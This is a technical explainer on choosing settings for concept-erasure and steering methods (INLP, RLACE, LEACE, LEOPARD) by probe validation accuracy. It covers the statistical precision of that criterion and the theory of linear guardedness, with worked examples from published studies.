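# Choosing hyperparameters for representation editing by validation accuracy: what the criterion can and cannot show

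## What is edited in a representation, and which settings must be chosen

Representation editing techniques change how a neural network behaves by altering its internal activations, without retraining the whole network. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer computes for an input is the representation of that input at that layer, a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An edit is any change to this vector, whether it removes a property of the input or pushes the property towards some value. Researchers edit representations to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender, for example, or to learn whether a network relies on a property at all, by removing the property and observing the output.

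All of these methods have settings that must be chosen, such as the layer to edit and the number of directions to remove. In many studies, researchers choose them using a small classifier's accuracy at predicting the property from the representations, measured on examples held out of its training. How much they can conclude from that accuracy depends on what the edit does and which setting they are choosing.

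### Labels and probes

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) further trained a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a widely used collection of bird photographs. The kind of bird is the task label. The network should predict it, and an edit should leave information about it intact. The concept label records the property that the researchers want to erase or change, which here is the photograph's background, water or land.

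In the training photographs, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can do well by relying on the background. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link that holds in the data but need not hold elsewhere. If later photographs show ducks on lawns as often as on water, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used for fitting and tuning and the data the network is used on afterwards. Average accuracy can hide failures on the rarer combinations of bird and background, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the groups formed by combining the two labels (here, waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land).

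A researcher finds the background in the representation by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from representations. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the representation x by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and predicts "water" if the total w·x + b is positive. Dividing the weights w by their length gives a unit vector v, the direction in which this total rises fastest. Many methods treat v as the direction of the concept. These methods assume that a concept occupies a small number of straight directions in the space. Holstege and colleagues stress that training may instead have mixed the features of the bird with those of the background.

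Validation accuracy is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which usually come from the same distribution as its training data. It means little unless compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. If 60% of the photographs have land backgrounds, a probe with 60% accuracy may have learned nothing about backgrounds.

### Taking a direction out

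The basic operation in erasure is a projection. For a unit vector v, the edited representation is

x' = (I − vvᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix. The formula measures how far x extends along v and subtracts exactly that much. In two dimensions, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0). The extent of x along v is 3, so the edit subtracts 3v = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves x' = (3.2, −2.4), which has no extent along v at all. The same holds for every input. The probe that supplied v now computes the constant b for every photograph and has become useless.

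The rank of an edit is the number of independent directions it removes or alters. To remove several perpendicular directions from x at once, one makes them the columns of a matrix V and computes (I − VVᵀ)x.

Concept erasure is an edit meant to make a concept unpredictable from the representation. The methods below are designed for a narrower goal, linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept has lower expected loss (the penalty that training reduces) than a constant prediction. A nonlinear probe may still be able to predict the concept from a linearly guarded representation.

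**Iterative nullspace projection (INLP).** Removing the direction used by one linear probe rarely stops every other probe from detecting the concept, because several directions can each carry part of the signal. One probe might use the blue of the water, and after that is removed, a new one might use the line of the horizon. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the projection. The method fits a linear probe for the concept, projects its direction out of every representation, then fits a new probe on what remains, and so on. Because each probe is trained on data without the earlier directions, the directions are perpendicular to one another. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension from the data. The rounds combine into a single projection matrix, which the user can apply to new inputs.

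The number of rounds has ranged widely. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors. For short biographies, they ran 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on summed word vectors, and 300 on representations from BERT, a language model from 2018. In the biography experiments, they also trained each round's probe on data from one randomly chosen profession, to make gender hard to predict within professions as well as across them.

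**Adversarial linear erasure (RLACE).** INLP removes directions that predict the concept well, but removing a different direction may hurt prediction more. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) shows this for linear regression. If X holds one representation per row and y holds the labels, the best predictor has weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The single direction whose removal prevents linear regression from predicting y is Xᵀy, the covariance between representation and label. These two directions generally differ, so INLP may remove more directions than necessary.

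RLACE searches for the projection directly. It sets up a contest between a linear probe with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the summed loss ℓ(y, θᵀPx)

The probe's weights θ are chosen to minimize the loss, and the projection P to maximize it. The algorithm alternates between them. With P fixed, it takes a gradient step on θ, a small adjustment that lowers the loss. With θ fixed, it takes a step on P that raises the loss, then moves P back to the nearest permitted matrix. Projections of a fixed rank are hard to search over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection, so the algorithm also permits the averages. This is the relaxation that the R in RLACE refers to. The user sets k in advance. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), INLP and RLACE target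 the same end state when both are judged by the same family of linear probes and the same loss.

**Mean projection**, described in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), does not use a probe. It averages the representations of each class, here photographs with water and photographs with land, and takes the difference d between the two averages. One projection along d makes the averages equal. A concept with n classes needs n − 1 such projections.

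**LEACE.** Least-squares concept erasure also has a closed form, a formula that gives the answer without any search. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the edit that changes the representations least, in mean squared distance, among all edits of the form Px + b that reach linear guardedness. The edit first whitens the data, which means rescaling and rotating them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then projects out the directions that covary with the concept and undoes the whitening. For a binary concept, this removes at most one direction in the whitened space, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

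Written out for a binary concept, LEACE and mean projection look much alike. Let μ be the overall average of the representations and Σ their covariance matrix, and suppose that Σ has an inverse. Then:

- mean projection: x' = x − d (dᵀx) / (dᵀd)
- LEACE: x' = x − d (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of d. Mean projection sets that multiple from the vector's component along d, while LEACE also accounts for how the dimensions vary together. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, describe such methods as projections with the same kernel (the set of directions sent to zero) but different ranges (the spaces in which the edited vectors end up).

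### Pushing instead of removing

Steering adds a vector to the representation to change the model's behaviour. In its simplest form the vector is again the difference of means:

x' = x + αd

If d runs from the land average to the water average, a positive α moves every photograph towards "water" and a negative α moves it towards "land". The size of α determines how far. Steering shifts all photographs by the same amount, so it preserves their differences along d, whereas projection removes those differences by giving all photographs the same value along d.

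Some methods fall between the two. One is AlterRep, included in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024). It uses the probe directions that INLP finds to move each representation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries, again with a strength α. The paper also includes gradient-based edits, which search for a small change to x that makes a nonlinear probe predict the desired value. A radius ε limits how much each coordinate may change.

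### What the user has to decide

| Method | Source of the direction | Rank or rounds | Strength | Probe training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | weights of successive probes | number of rounds | full removal | learning rate, regularisation |
| RLACE | contest between probe and projection | rank k | full removal | learning rates for probe and projection, regularisation |
| Mean projection | difference of class means | one direction for a binary concept | full removal | no probe |
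| LEACE | covariance of representation and concept | at most one direction for a binary concept | full removal | no probe |
| Steering by difference of means | difference of class means | one direction | α | no probe |

Every method in the table also requires choosing a layer to edit. Holstege and colleagues (2024) edited the last layer, then trained a new linear classifier for the task on the edited representations. Canby and colleagues describe the other common approach, which is to pass the edited vector through the remaining layers of the unchanged network. Belrose and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by applying LEACE to each one in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Smaller decisions come before the edit, such as whether to compress the representations, as Holstege and colleagues did for Waterbirds by reducing them to 300 dimensions.

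Strength and rank both control how much an edit does. Canby and colleagues give names to the two things at stake. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the targeted property, as read by an independent probe, and selectivity is how little it changes properties it was not meant to touch. (Some papers on probing use "selectivity" for the gap between a probe's performance on real labels and on nonsense ones.)

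The learning rate sets the size of the steps in a probe's training, and regularisation penalises large weights. Both settings matter in INLP because the probe's weights determine the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines, linear classifiers that find the widest gap between two classes. As Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain, the points at the edges of the classes determine the direction of that gap, and a parameter trades its width against misclassified points. Changing this parameter may therefore change the direction. Two probes can classify the held-out photographs equally well with weights that point in different directions, and INLP would then produce two different edits.

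### Three uses of validation accuracy

Studies use validation accuracy for at least three jobs, and the same number can be good news in one and bad news in another.

To choose a probe, a researcher trains several with different learning rates, penalties or architectures and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. Canby and colleagues chose between linear and nonlinear probes this way, and a nonlinear probe always scored highest. They used the selected probes to measure edits. In INLP, however, the probe makes the edit, so the selected probe's weights would determine what is removed from the representation.

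The researcher must also decide when to stop erasing. After each round, they fit a new probe to the edited representations and check whether it still beats chance. Here, a low score is the aim. Ravfogel and colleagues describe INLP as a loop that continues until no further classifier can be trained, although their formal algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. Holstege and colleagues (2024) test statistically whether a logistic regression on the direction under consideration achieves lower loss than always predicting the majority class. For RLACE, the 2022 paper recommends the smallest k that maximises the probe's loss. He et al. describe a related check on finished edits, called probe-to-chance, which measures the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 on this measure, however common each label is. For plain accuracy,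 the target depends on the label frequencies. In the 2022 paper's biographies, always guessing the more common gender is right 53.52% of the time, so erasure should bring a probe's accuracy down to about that figure.

Plain steering has no equivalent of this stopping test. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves their positions relative to each other unchanged, so a probe fitted after the edit can separate water from land exactly as well as before. Only a probe fitted before the edit and not refitted would give different predictions.

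Researchers can also use validation accuracy to choose which layer to edit. They train a probe at every layer and edit the layer with the highest accuracy, reasoning that a property that is easy to read at a layer should be easy to change there. Choosing a probe also involves looking for high accuracy, but among classifiers at a single layer.

In a single INLP experiment, a researcher may pick the layer where a probe scores highest, tune the probe in each round for the highest score on the remaining data, and stop when even the best probe has fallen to chance. The stopping decision therefore depends on how well the probes were tuned. A final score at chance may mean that the remaining representation contains no linearly decodable information about the background, or only that the last probes had a poor learning rate.

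## Published practice: how validation accuracy is used to choose settings

Papers on concept erasure leave researchers a lot of freedom over how much to remove, and even a method's inventors do not always follow their own stated rule. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced INLP, set the number of rounds by hand instead of continuing until no probe could predict the concept. In an appendix, they call the number used in one experiment "somehow arbitrary".

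In that experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, then tried to erase information about whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. In the most lopsided version of the data, where African American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%. It also narrowed the true-positive-rate gap from 0.45 to 0.15. This gap is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier recognises true members of a class. The researchers plotted both figures against the number of rounds of erasure. Over the first 180 rounds, accuracy fell only slightly while the gap narrowed a great deal. They suggest using such a curve to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, a decision that does not involve the accuracy of a probe for dialect.

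### Choosing how many directions to remove

A fixed number of rounds can easily be too many. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared a single mean projection with the 35 rounds of INLP that the original paper used on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. They observed that most of INLP's effects came after it had reached linear guardedness. Checking probe accuracy after each round would probably have ended the process sooner. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds another reason to stop early. Each projection shortens the vectors, and enough projections would reduce them to zero. The paper proposes a nonlinear alternative to INLP, but its algorithm takes the stopping criterion as an input, so the user still has to supply one.

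Ravfogel and colleagues, who invented RLACE, recommend the smallest rank that removes the concept, and their results on biographies show why. They could predict gender from BERT's representations with 52.48% accuracy after removing one direction and 52.77% after removing 100. Both figures are slightly below the chance level of 53.52%, so they give no reason to prefer either rank. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession favors the smaller rank, because it fell from 79.14% before the edit to 78.86% with one direction removed and 77.28% with 100 removed.

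Even at a fixed rank, RLACE requires choosing among projections. The probe and projection are trained against each other, and this training does not converge smoothly, so the last projection may not be the best. In the word-vector experiment, the researchers paused after every 1,000 batches, froze the projection, trained the probe until it stopped improving, and recorded its loss. After 50,000 steps, they kept the projection with the highest loss out of about 50. They had also chosen the learning rate by trying values on the development (validation) set.

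Retraining the probe before scoring it is essential, as one of the paper's comparison methods shows. That method trains BERT and a gender probe together, adjusting BERT to make the probe fail. The probe's final accuracy was below 55%, which the researchers note is commonly taken as a sign of success. But new probes trained on the same representations predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, so the training had made one particular probe fail while leaving almost all of the gender information in place.

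Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) give an explicit rule for choosing the rank in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes the representations of all concept classes follow the same distribution, and aims to defeat both linear and nonlinear probes. The rank is the number of dimensions the projection keeps, so a larger rank means a weaker edit. They suggest setting a threshold on an erasure score, such as validation accuracy, and taking the largest rank that meets it. Alternatively, a researcher can plot erasure and usefulness against rank and look for a plateau.

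A one-point change in the threshold can change task accuracy by more than 11 points. On the biographies, a version of LEOPARD that applies LEACE first left gender accuracy at 55.9% when it kept 150 dimensions and 54.1% when it kept 50. If these were the only candidates, a threshold of 56% would select 150 dimensions and a threshold of 55% would select 50. The accuracy of a classifier predicting occupation, which was 80.0% before erasure, would be 65.5% with 150 dimensions and 54.1% with 50. The paper states that no rank is best for every purpose, and its fairness section also presents results for ranks of 250 and 350.

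The other score they propose is description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to reach a given performance. A longer description means better erasure. The two scores can rank methods differently. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, on the biographies. KRaM did better on probe accuracy, where lower is better (56.4% against 58.8%), while FaRM did better on description length (236.9 kilobits against 211.8).

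Some researchers still fix the number of directions in advance. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted whether answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were helpful. They wanted to erase information about the answer's author, such as country or reputation, without using labels for these attributes. Their method measures how the representation of an answer varies together with that of the author's self-description, and removes the k directions where the link is strongest. The link weakens gradually from one direction to the next, so there is no obvious place to stop. They used k = 50 for all their main results.

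The same 50 directions had quite different effects across attributes and sites:

| Site and attribute | Gap between groups, before → after (points) | Accuracy on helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow, country | 11.5 → 2.0 | 67.4% → 65.1% |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 → 4.2 | 61.0% → 57.1% |
| StackOverflow, gender | 0.3 → 1.5 | 56.7% → 54.3% |

The figures are averages over three language models, and the gap is again in true positive rates. StackOverflow had almost no gender gap to correct, and the edit made both figures worse. Shao and colleagues also plotted the gap against k and describe k as controlling the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The label-based method in their comparison removes fewer directions, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from k.

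Holstege and colleagues use statistical tests to choose the number of directions. Their method searches for concept directions and task directions together, in two nested loops. The inner loop finds task directions and sets them aside, and the outer loop collects concept directions. Each loop ends when the latest direction fails its test.

### Choosing the probes that judge an edit

In a study of how BERT predicts singular and plural verbs, Canby and colleagues judged edits to the model using probes they had selected by validation accuracy. For each layer and each of two properties, the grammatical number of the subject and that of a distracting noun, they tried a range of settings and made a separate selection.

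They trained the judging probes behind that score on 40% of the sentences, trained the probes that guide the edits on another 40%, and kept the rest for testing. They also subsampled the judging probes' data, including the validation sets, until the two properties were independent. Otherwise, a probe for the subject could have scored well by partly relying on the other noun. They left the correlation in place for the probes that guide the edits because researchers cannot always remove it in practice.

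Canby and colleagues used a different criterion to choose the strength of the edits. They reported each method at the strength that gave the highest harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, a mean that is low if either one is low. For RLACE in the final layer, that strength was a rank of 33, although the method's inventors had found that removing one direction was enough in their own experiments. The two teams were working on different tasks, and they also used different tests. The inventors wanted a new probe to fail, whereas Canby and colleagues checked what an existing probe would predict from the edited vectors.

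### Why researchers rely on it

Once a researcher has stored the representations, fitting a logistic regression probe and measuring its accuracy takes little time and does not require running the network again. This makes it practical to train 300 probes in a row, as the INLP paper did, or to compare 100 ranks over five repeated runs, as the RLACE paper did. Testing the network's behaviour would mean passing every edited vector through the remaining layers for every setting.

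It also needs only labels for the concept, which helps when the representations have no single intended use. Word vectors, for example, may be used in a translation system or a search engine, and whoever edits them may not know which. Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend their threshold rule partly for such cases, where there is no task accuracy to measure.

Sometimes even the concept labels don't have to be assigned by hand. In the word-vector experiments, the researchers measured how far each word lies along the direction from "she" to "he", and labelled the 7,500 words at each end as female-biased or male-biased. Because the labels come from this direction, it separates the two groups by construction. The perfect accuracy of a linear probe before the edit is therefore little evidence of how the vectors encode gender.

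Finally, the score lets researchers compare algorithms as different as INLP, RLACE and LEOPARD, because the same kind of probe can test the output of all three. Some of the differences are too large to doubt. After INLP removed a single direction from BERT's representations of the biographies, a probe could still predict gender with 98.98% accuracy, compared with 52.48% after RLACE removed one.

### How precise the score is

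Near chance, where researchers decide whether to stop, the differences are much smaller. Accuracy on a sample varies by luck, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the probe's true accuracy and n is the number of validation examples. With 1,000 examples and a balanced label, the standard error at chance is √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 51% is less than one standard error above 50%, so it cannot show that any information remains. Nor can it show that none does.

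The next table shows the formula's results for several validation set sizes. The last column gives the score a probe must exceed to be significantly better than chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Validation examples | Chance level | Standard error (points) | Score to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 5.6 | 59.2% |
| 400 | 50% | 2.5 | 54.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.6 | 52.6% |
| 3,150 (RLACE paper, word vectors) | 50% | 0.9 | 51.5% |
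| 39,369 (RLACE paper, biographies) | about 53.5% | 0.25 | 53.9% |

Validation sets can be small in practice. *C²U in RAG* (2026), on removing concepts from systems that look up documents before answering, fits both INLP and LEACE on 400 labelled examples at a time. Holding out a fifth of such a set to decide when to stop would give 80 validation examples. With that few, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would usually be indistinguishable from one at chance.

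The RLACE paper treats an attribute of an image, such as a smile, as removed when a probe scores less than one point above the majority class. How reliable this threshold is depends on the number of examples. Suppose a researcher with 1,000 balanced examples stops when accuracy falls below 51%. If the edit has removed everything and the probe's true accuracy is 50%, the probe will still score above 51% about a quarter of the time, and the researcher will keep removing directions unnecessarily. If the true accuracy is 52%, the probe will score below 51% about as often, and the researcher will stop too soon.

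A significance test accounts for sample size, but a rule that stops at the first non-significant result will tend to stop earlier when there are fewer validation examples, even when the representations contain just as much information. With 1,000 examples, a probe whose true accuracy is 52% will fail to beat chance significantly about two times in three. Detecting a true accuracy of 51% four times out of five would take about 15,500 examples.

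### Reporting the best of many settings

Choosing among settings adds a further error. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, that setting probably happened to suit the validation examples, so its score will overstate its true accuracy. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors on 1,000 examples are independent, the best will score about 53% on average. In practice, probes tested on the same examples make many of the same mistakes, which usually reduces the overstatement.

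In erasure, this optimism can make an edit look either less or more thorough than it is. A researcher who tunes 20 probes after each round of INLP and uses only the best score may see 53% accuracy when no information remains, and continue removing directions. If the researcher instead compares 20 edits and keeps the one with the lowest probe accuracy, that edit will tend to look more thorough than it is. The second risk applies to RLACE, which chooses among about 50 projections. If the errors were independent and RLACE chose by accuracy instead of loss, the projection selected from 50 equally good ones would look about two percentage points better than it was on 3,150 examples.

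The usual remedy is to score the chosen setting on a third set of examples that played no part in the choice. The RLACE researchers did this by training new logistic regressions after choosing a projection and testing them on 4,500 words and 98,344 biographies, so the reported test scores are not inflated by the selection as the development scores are. Canby and colleagues report each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability. If they used the same sentences to choose the strength and compute the score, the scores are slightly too high, but only by a few thousandths at most, because the standard errors are below 0.002.

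Accuracy on a separate test set is not inflated by a lucky choice of setting, but the test set usually comes from the same source as the training and validation data. The INLP paper lists as a limitation that the method assumes plentiful training data from the same distribution as the test data, a condition the paper describes as "hard to achieve in practice".

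## Theory: what a probe at chance accuracy guarantees

Unlimited validation examples from the right distribution would remove the errors described so far, but a probe at chance accuracy would still leave much uncertain about what the edited representation contains. In place of accuracy, the theory of concept erasure gives an exact condition on the average representation of each class.

### Equal class averages

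Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor beats a constant prediction under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is convex, and so is the loss that support vector machines use. *LEACE* proves that, for a binary concept, guardedness holds exactly when the two classes have the same average representation. In the bird photographs, the average representation over water backgrounds would have to equal the average over land backgrounds.

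Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex and the predictor is linear. Convexity means that any linear predictor's average loss on the water photographs is at least the loss of its average prediction for them. Linearity means that this average prediction equals its prediction at the average water photograph. The same holds for land. If the two averages coincide, both predictions are the same number, so the predictor does no better than one that always outputs that number.

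Equal averages are also necessary. Start a logistic regression at the best constant prediction, with all weights at zero and the constant b set so that the predicted probability of "water" equals its frequency p. Write μ₁ for the average water representation and μ₀ for the average land representation. At this point, the slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

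If the averages differ, the slope is not zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant.

The theorem reduces erasure to a problem with a closed-form solution. Let d = μ₁ − μ₀. An edit of the form Px + b changes the difference between the class averages from d to Pd, so it achieves guardedness exactly when Pd = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least. The amount an edit subtracts from each coordinate must have the same covariance with the concept as the coordinate itself. The smallest such amount is a multiple of dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), the linear score that correlates best with the concept. Each coordinate's multiple is proportional to its entry in d, which gives the LEACE formula stated earlier.

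An example in the paper's appendix shows how LEACE can change a representation less than an ordinary orthogonal projection does. The first number in the representation is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, the concept is another, independent coin flip, and the second number in the representation is the sum of the two. All the information about the concept is in the second number. Orthogonal projection sets that number to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first number, which keeps the part unrelated to the concept and reduces the mean squared change to 1.

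LEACE doesn't require choosing a number of rounds, because the averages and covariances determine the whole edit. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Where the guarantee stops

The averages are exactly equal only on the examples used to compute them. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on those examples must end up at chance, so its failure there is not evidence about new data.

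Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, measured the gap in a simulation. Each representation had 1,024 independent standard normal numbers, and the concept was the sign of the first. The researchers estimated the difference between the positive and negative averages from a sample, projected it out, trained a new probe on 2,000 other examples and tested it on 2,000 more. When they estimated the difference from 100 examples, the probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 88.1% of the time. With 8,000 examples, this fell to 57.2%, still above the 50% expected by chance. At 100 examples, the noise in the estimated difference is about four times as long as the true difference, so the edit mostly removes a random direction.

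Guardedness also determines only what an edit removes. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one, for any label, including the task label. Comparing LEACE with mean projection by refitting such classifiers will therefore show no difference, however much the edited vectors differ.

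The two edits can affect a frozen network very differently. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, which is the same as mean projection when the concept is binary. Removing random directions of the same rank left the loss at 0.69. Both erasure methods have the same guarantee against linear probes, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer one over the other.

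### Accuracy and loss

Chance accuracy is a weaker condition than guardedness when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a concept holds for 99% of examples in one half of the data and 81% in the other, or 90% overall. Suppose also that after an edit, a probe can still tell from the representation which half an example belongs to, but nothing else.

"Yes" is the better guess in both halves, so the probe predicts "yes" everywhere and scores 90%. That is chance level. The probabilities behind its guesses are nevertheless much better than a constant. Measured in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms, the losses are:

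- constant prediction of 0.90: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325
- prediction of 0.99 or 0.81, depending on the half: (0.056 + 0.486)/2 ≈ 0.271

Knowing the edited representation still removes a sixth of the uncertainty about the concept. The class averages also differ. If the remaining feature is 1 in the first half of the examples and 0 in the second, it averages 0.55 among examples with the concept and 0.05 among those without it. A researcher who stops erasing once accuracy falls to 90% would stop here, but the probe would score 0.75 on the ranking measure that He and colleagues use, so the edit would not pass.

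*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which a probe has near-chance loss but 100% accuracy. The labels are balanced, and the probe always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the loss is 0.673 nats, compared with 0.693 for always predicting one half. Such a probe cannot be the best linear one, because multiplying its weights by a large number would bring the loss close to zero. But heavy regularisation or early stopping could produce it. A loss near chance is therefore informative only if training would have found a lower loss where one existed.

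Suppose a concept is balanced and no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy more than ε above 50%. The same paper shows that any linear classifier with two outcomes, trained on the representation for any purpose, then gives each outcome at rates that differ between the two groups by at most 2ε. For example, if the best possible accuracy is 52%, the rates differ by at most four percentage points.

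The guarantee requires balanced classes. In the example with the two halves, no linear classifier beats the 90% chance level, so ε is zero. But a classifier that outputs which half an example is in would answer "first" for 55% of the examples with the concept and 5% of those without it.

### What a linear probe can miss

The bound also depends on the most accurate linear classifier, and a trained probe may not be that classifier. Four equal-sized clusters of points at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) show the difference. The concept is present in the first two and absent in the other two.

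Both classes average (0, 0), so the representation linearly guards the concept. Logistic regression can do no better than zero weights and 50% accuracy. The product of the two coordinates is positive exactly when the concept is present, so a nonlinear probe that learned this rule would be right every time. When a linear probe is at chance, a nonlinear probe may score anywhere from chance to 100%.

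A straight line can beat chance on these points. One that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) puts three of the four clusters on the correct side, for an accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression doesn't choose it, because the penalty for misclassifying the cluster at (−1, −1) with high confidence outweighs the gains on the other clusters. If every line scored 50% on balanced labels, the two classes would have the same distribution along every direction and therefore the same distribution overall, so nonlinear probes would also score at chance. But training any number of probes cannot establish that every line scores 50%, since each probe minimises its own loss instead of searching all lines for the highest accuracy.

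Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop all nonlinear probes from recovering a concept without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form. They also note that earlier nonlinear erasers, each built to defeat one family of nonlinear probes, did not work well against other families.

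Earlier work on erasure relied on the argument that linear guardedness is enough if the classifier trained on the edited representation is also linear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of this for a binary concept and a classifier with two outcomes, using simplified probes that can output only one of two fixed probabilities. Suppose a second probe predicts gender from the classifier's yes-or-no answer. The classifier compares a linear score with a threshold, and the second probe can only keep its answer, reverse it or ignore it, so the two together amount to a single linear probe on the representation. If every such probe fails, so does the combination. The theorem requires guardedness against these simplified probes, which is stricter than requiring equal averages, and the four clusters do not meet this requirement.

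The argument fails when there are more than two outcomes. A linear classifier with four classes can learn to predict a point's cluster, since a straight line separates each pair of clusters, and the predicted cluster determines the concept. Each of the four scores is a linear function of the representation, and a linear probe cannot use it to predict the concept better than chance, but picking the highest score is nonlinear.

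The researchers tested this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with RLACE. They trained a multiclass classifier together with a gender probe that saw only its predicted class, so that the classes would reveal as much about gender as possible. Between four and eight classes were enough to recover almost all the gender information on held-out biographies. These classes were artificial and did not correspond to professions. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers to tell two professions apart, for 15 random pairs, much less information leaked. The experiment therefore shows that a leak is possible but does not estimate how often normal training would produce one. The possibility matters for language models, whose last step is a linear classifier over tens of thousands of words.

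### Why INLP needs many directions and RLACE one

The theorem about averages also explains why, on these biographies, removing one direction was enough with RLACE but left gender almost fully predictable with INLP. RLACE's result shows that only one dimension has to be removed to stop a linear probe from predicting gender, though a researcher who had only run INLP might conclude that BERT spreads gender over many.

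A probe's weights point in the direction where the gap between the class means is largest relative to the spread within each class. To stop all linear probes, an edit must remove d, the direction of the gap itself. The two directions can differ because a small gap with little spread can separate the classes better than a large gap with a lot of spread.

Suppose one number in a representation averages 10 units higher for water than for land, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class. Another averages 1 unit higher, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Assume both are normally distributed and independent within each class, and the classes are equally common. The best linear probe weights the two numbers in the ratio 0.4 to 16, so it relies almost entirely on the second, and it reaches 98.7% accuracy. Projecting out its direction leaves the first number nearly intact, and a new probe still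 scores 84%. Projecting out (10, 1), the difference between the class averages, makes the two classes' distributions identical, so a new probe scores exactly 50%.

INLP can take many rounds even with unlimited data. With a least-squares probe, the weights of the k-th probe are a combination of Σ⁻¹d, Σ⁻²d and so on up to Σ⁻ᵏd, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data and d is the difference between the class averages. The erasure is complete once some combination of these vectors equals d. The principal axes of the data are the perpendicular directions along which it is uncorrelated, and the number of rounds equals the number of different variances among the axes on which the class averages differ. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions and a different variance on almost every axis, INLP can take hundreds of rounds, even though removing d would be enough.

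Logistic regression and support vector machines choose their weights differently, but they also favour clean separation. An iterative method with a different goal, such as removing variance, would not have this problem, because the direction along which data varies most is also the one whose removal takes away the most variance. RLACE avoids it by searching for the projection itself. Belrose and colleagues report that, on the biographies, its solution came very close to that of LEACE.

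### The count depends on the coordinates

Jin and colleagues prove that stretching or mixing the features changes the number of rounds, as we would expect if that number depends on the spread of the data along each axis. They criticize the practice, found in recent work on video models, of treating the number of rounds as the number of dimensions a concept occupies.

In their construction, S and N are independent standard normal variables, the concept label is the sign of S, and the representation is (S + aN, N) for some number a. The map from (S, N) to the representation is a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height. It loses no information, because subtracting a times the second feature from the first gives back S. For any a, a single linear score predicts the label as well as possible, and a single-direction edit that keeps only N erases the label.

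The number of rounds nevertheless goes from one to two. The difference of class averages always points along (1, 0), since N has the same average in both classes. The least-squares probe has weights proportional to (1, −a), because it uses the second feature to cancel the noise in the first. These directions coincide only when a is zero, in which case one round completes the erasure.

With a = 1, the first round removes the direction (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1), along which the representation is proportional to S + 2N. A second probe can still use the S in this sum, and the second round removes the only remaining direction. The theorem holds for any finite amount of squared-weight regularisation.

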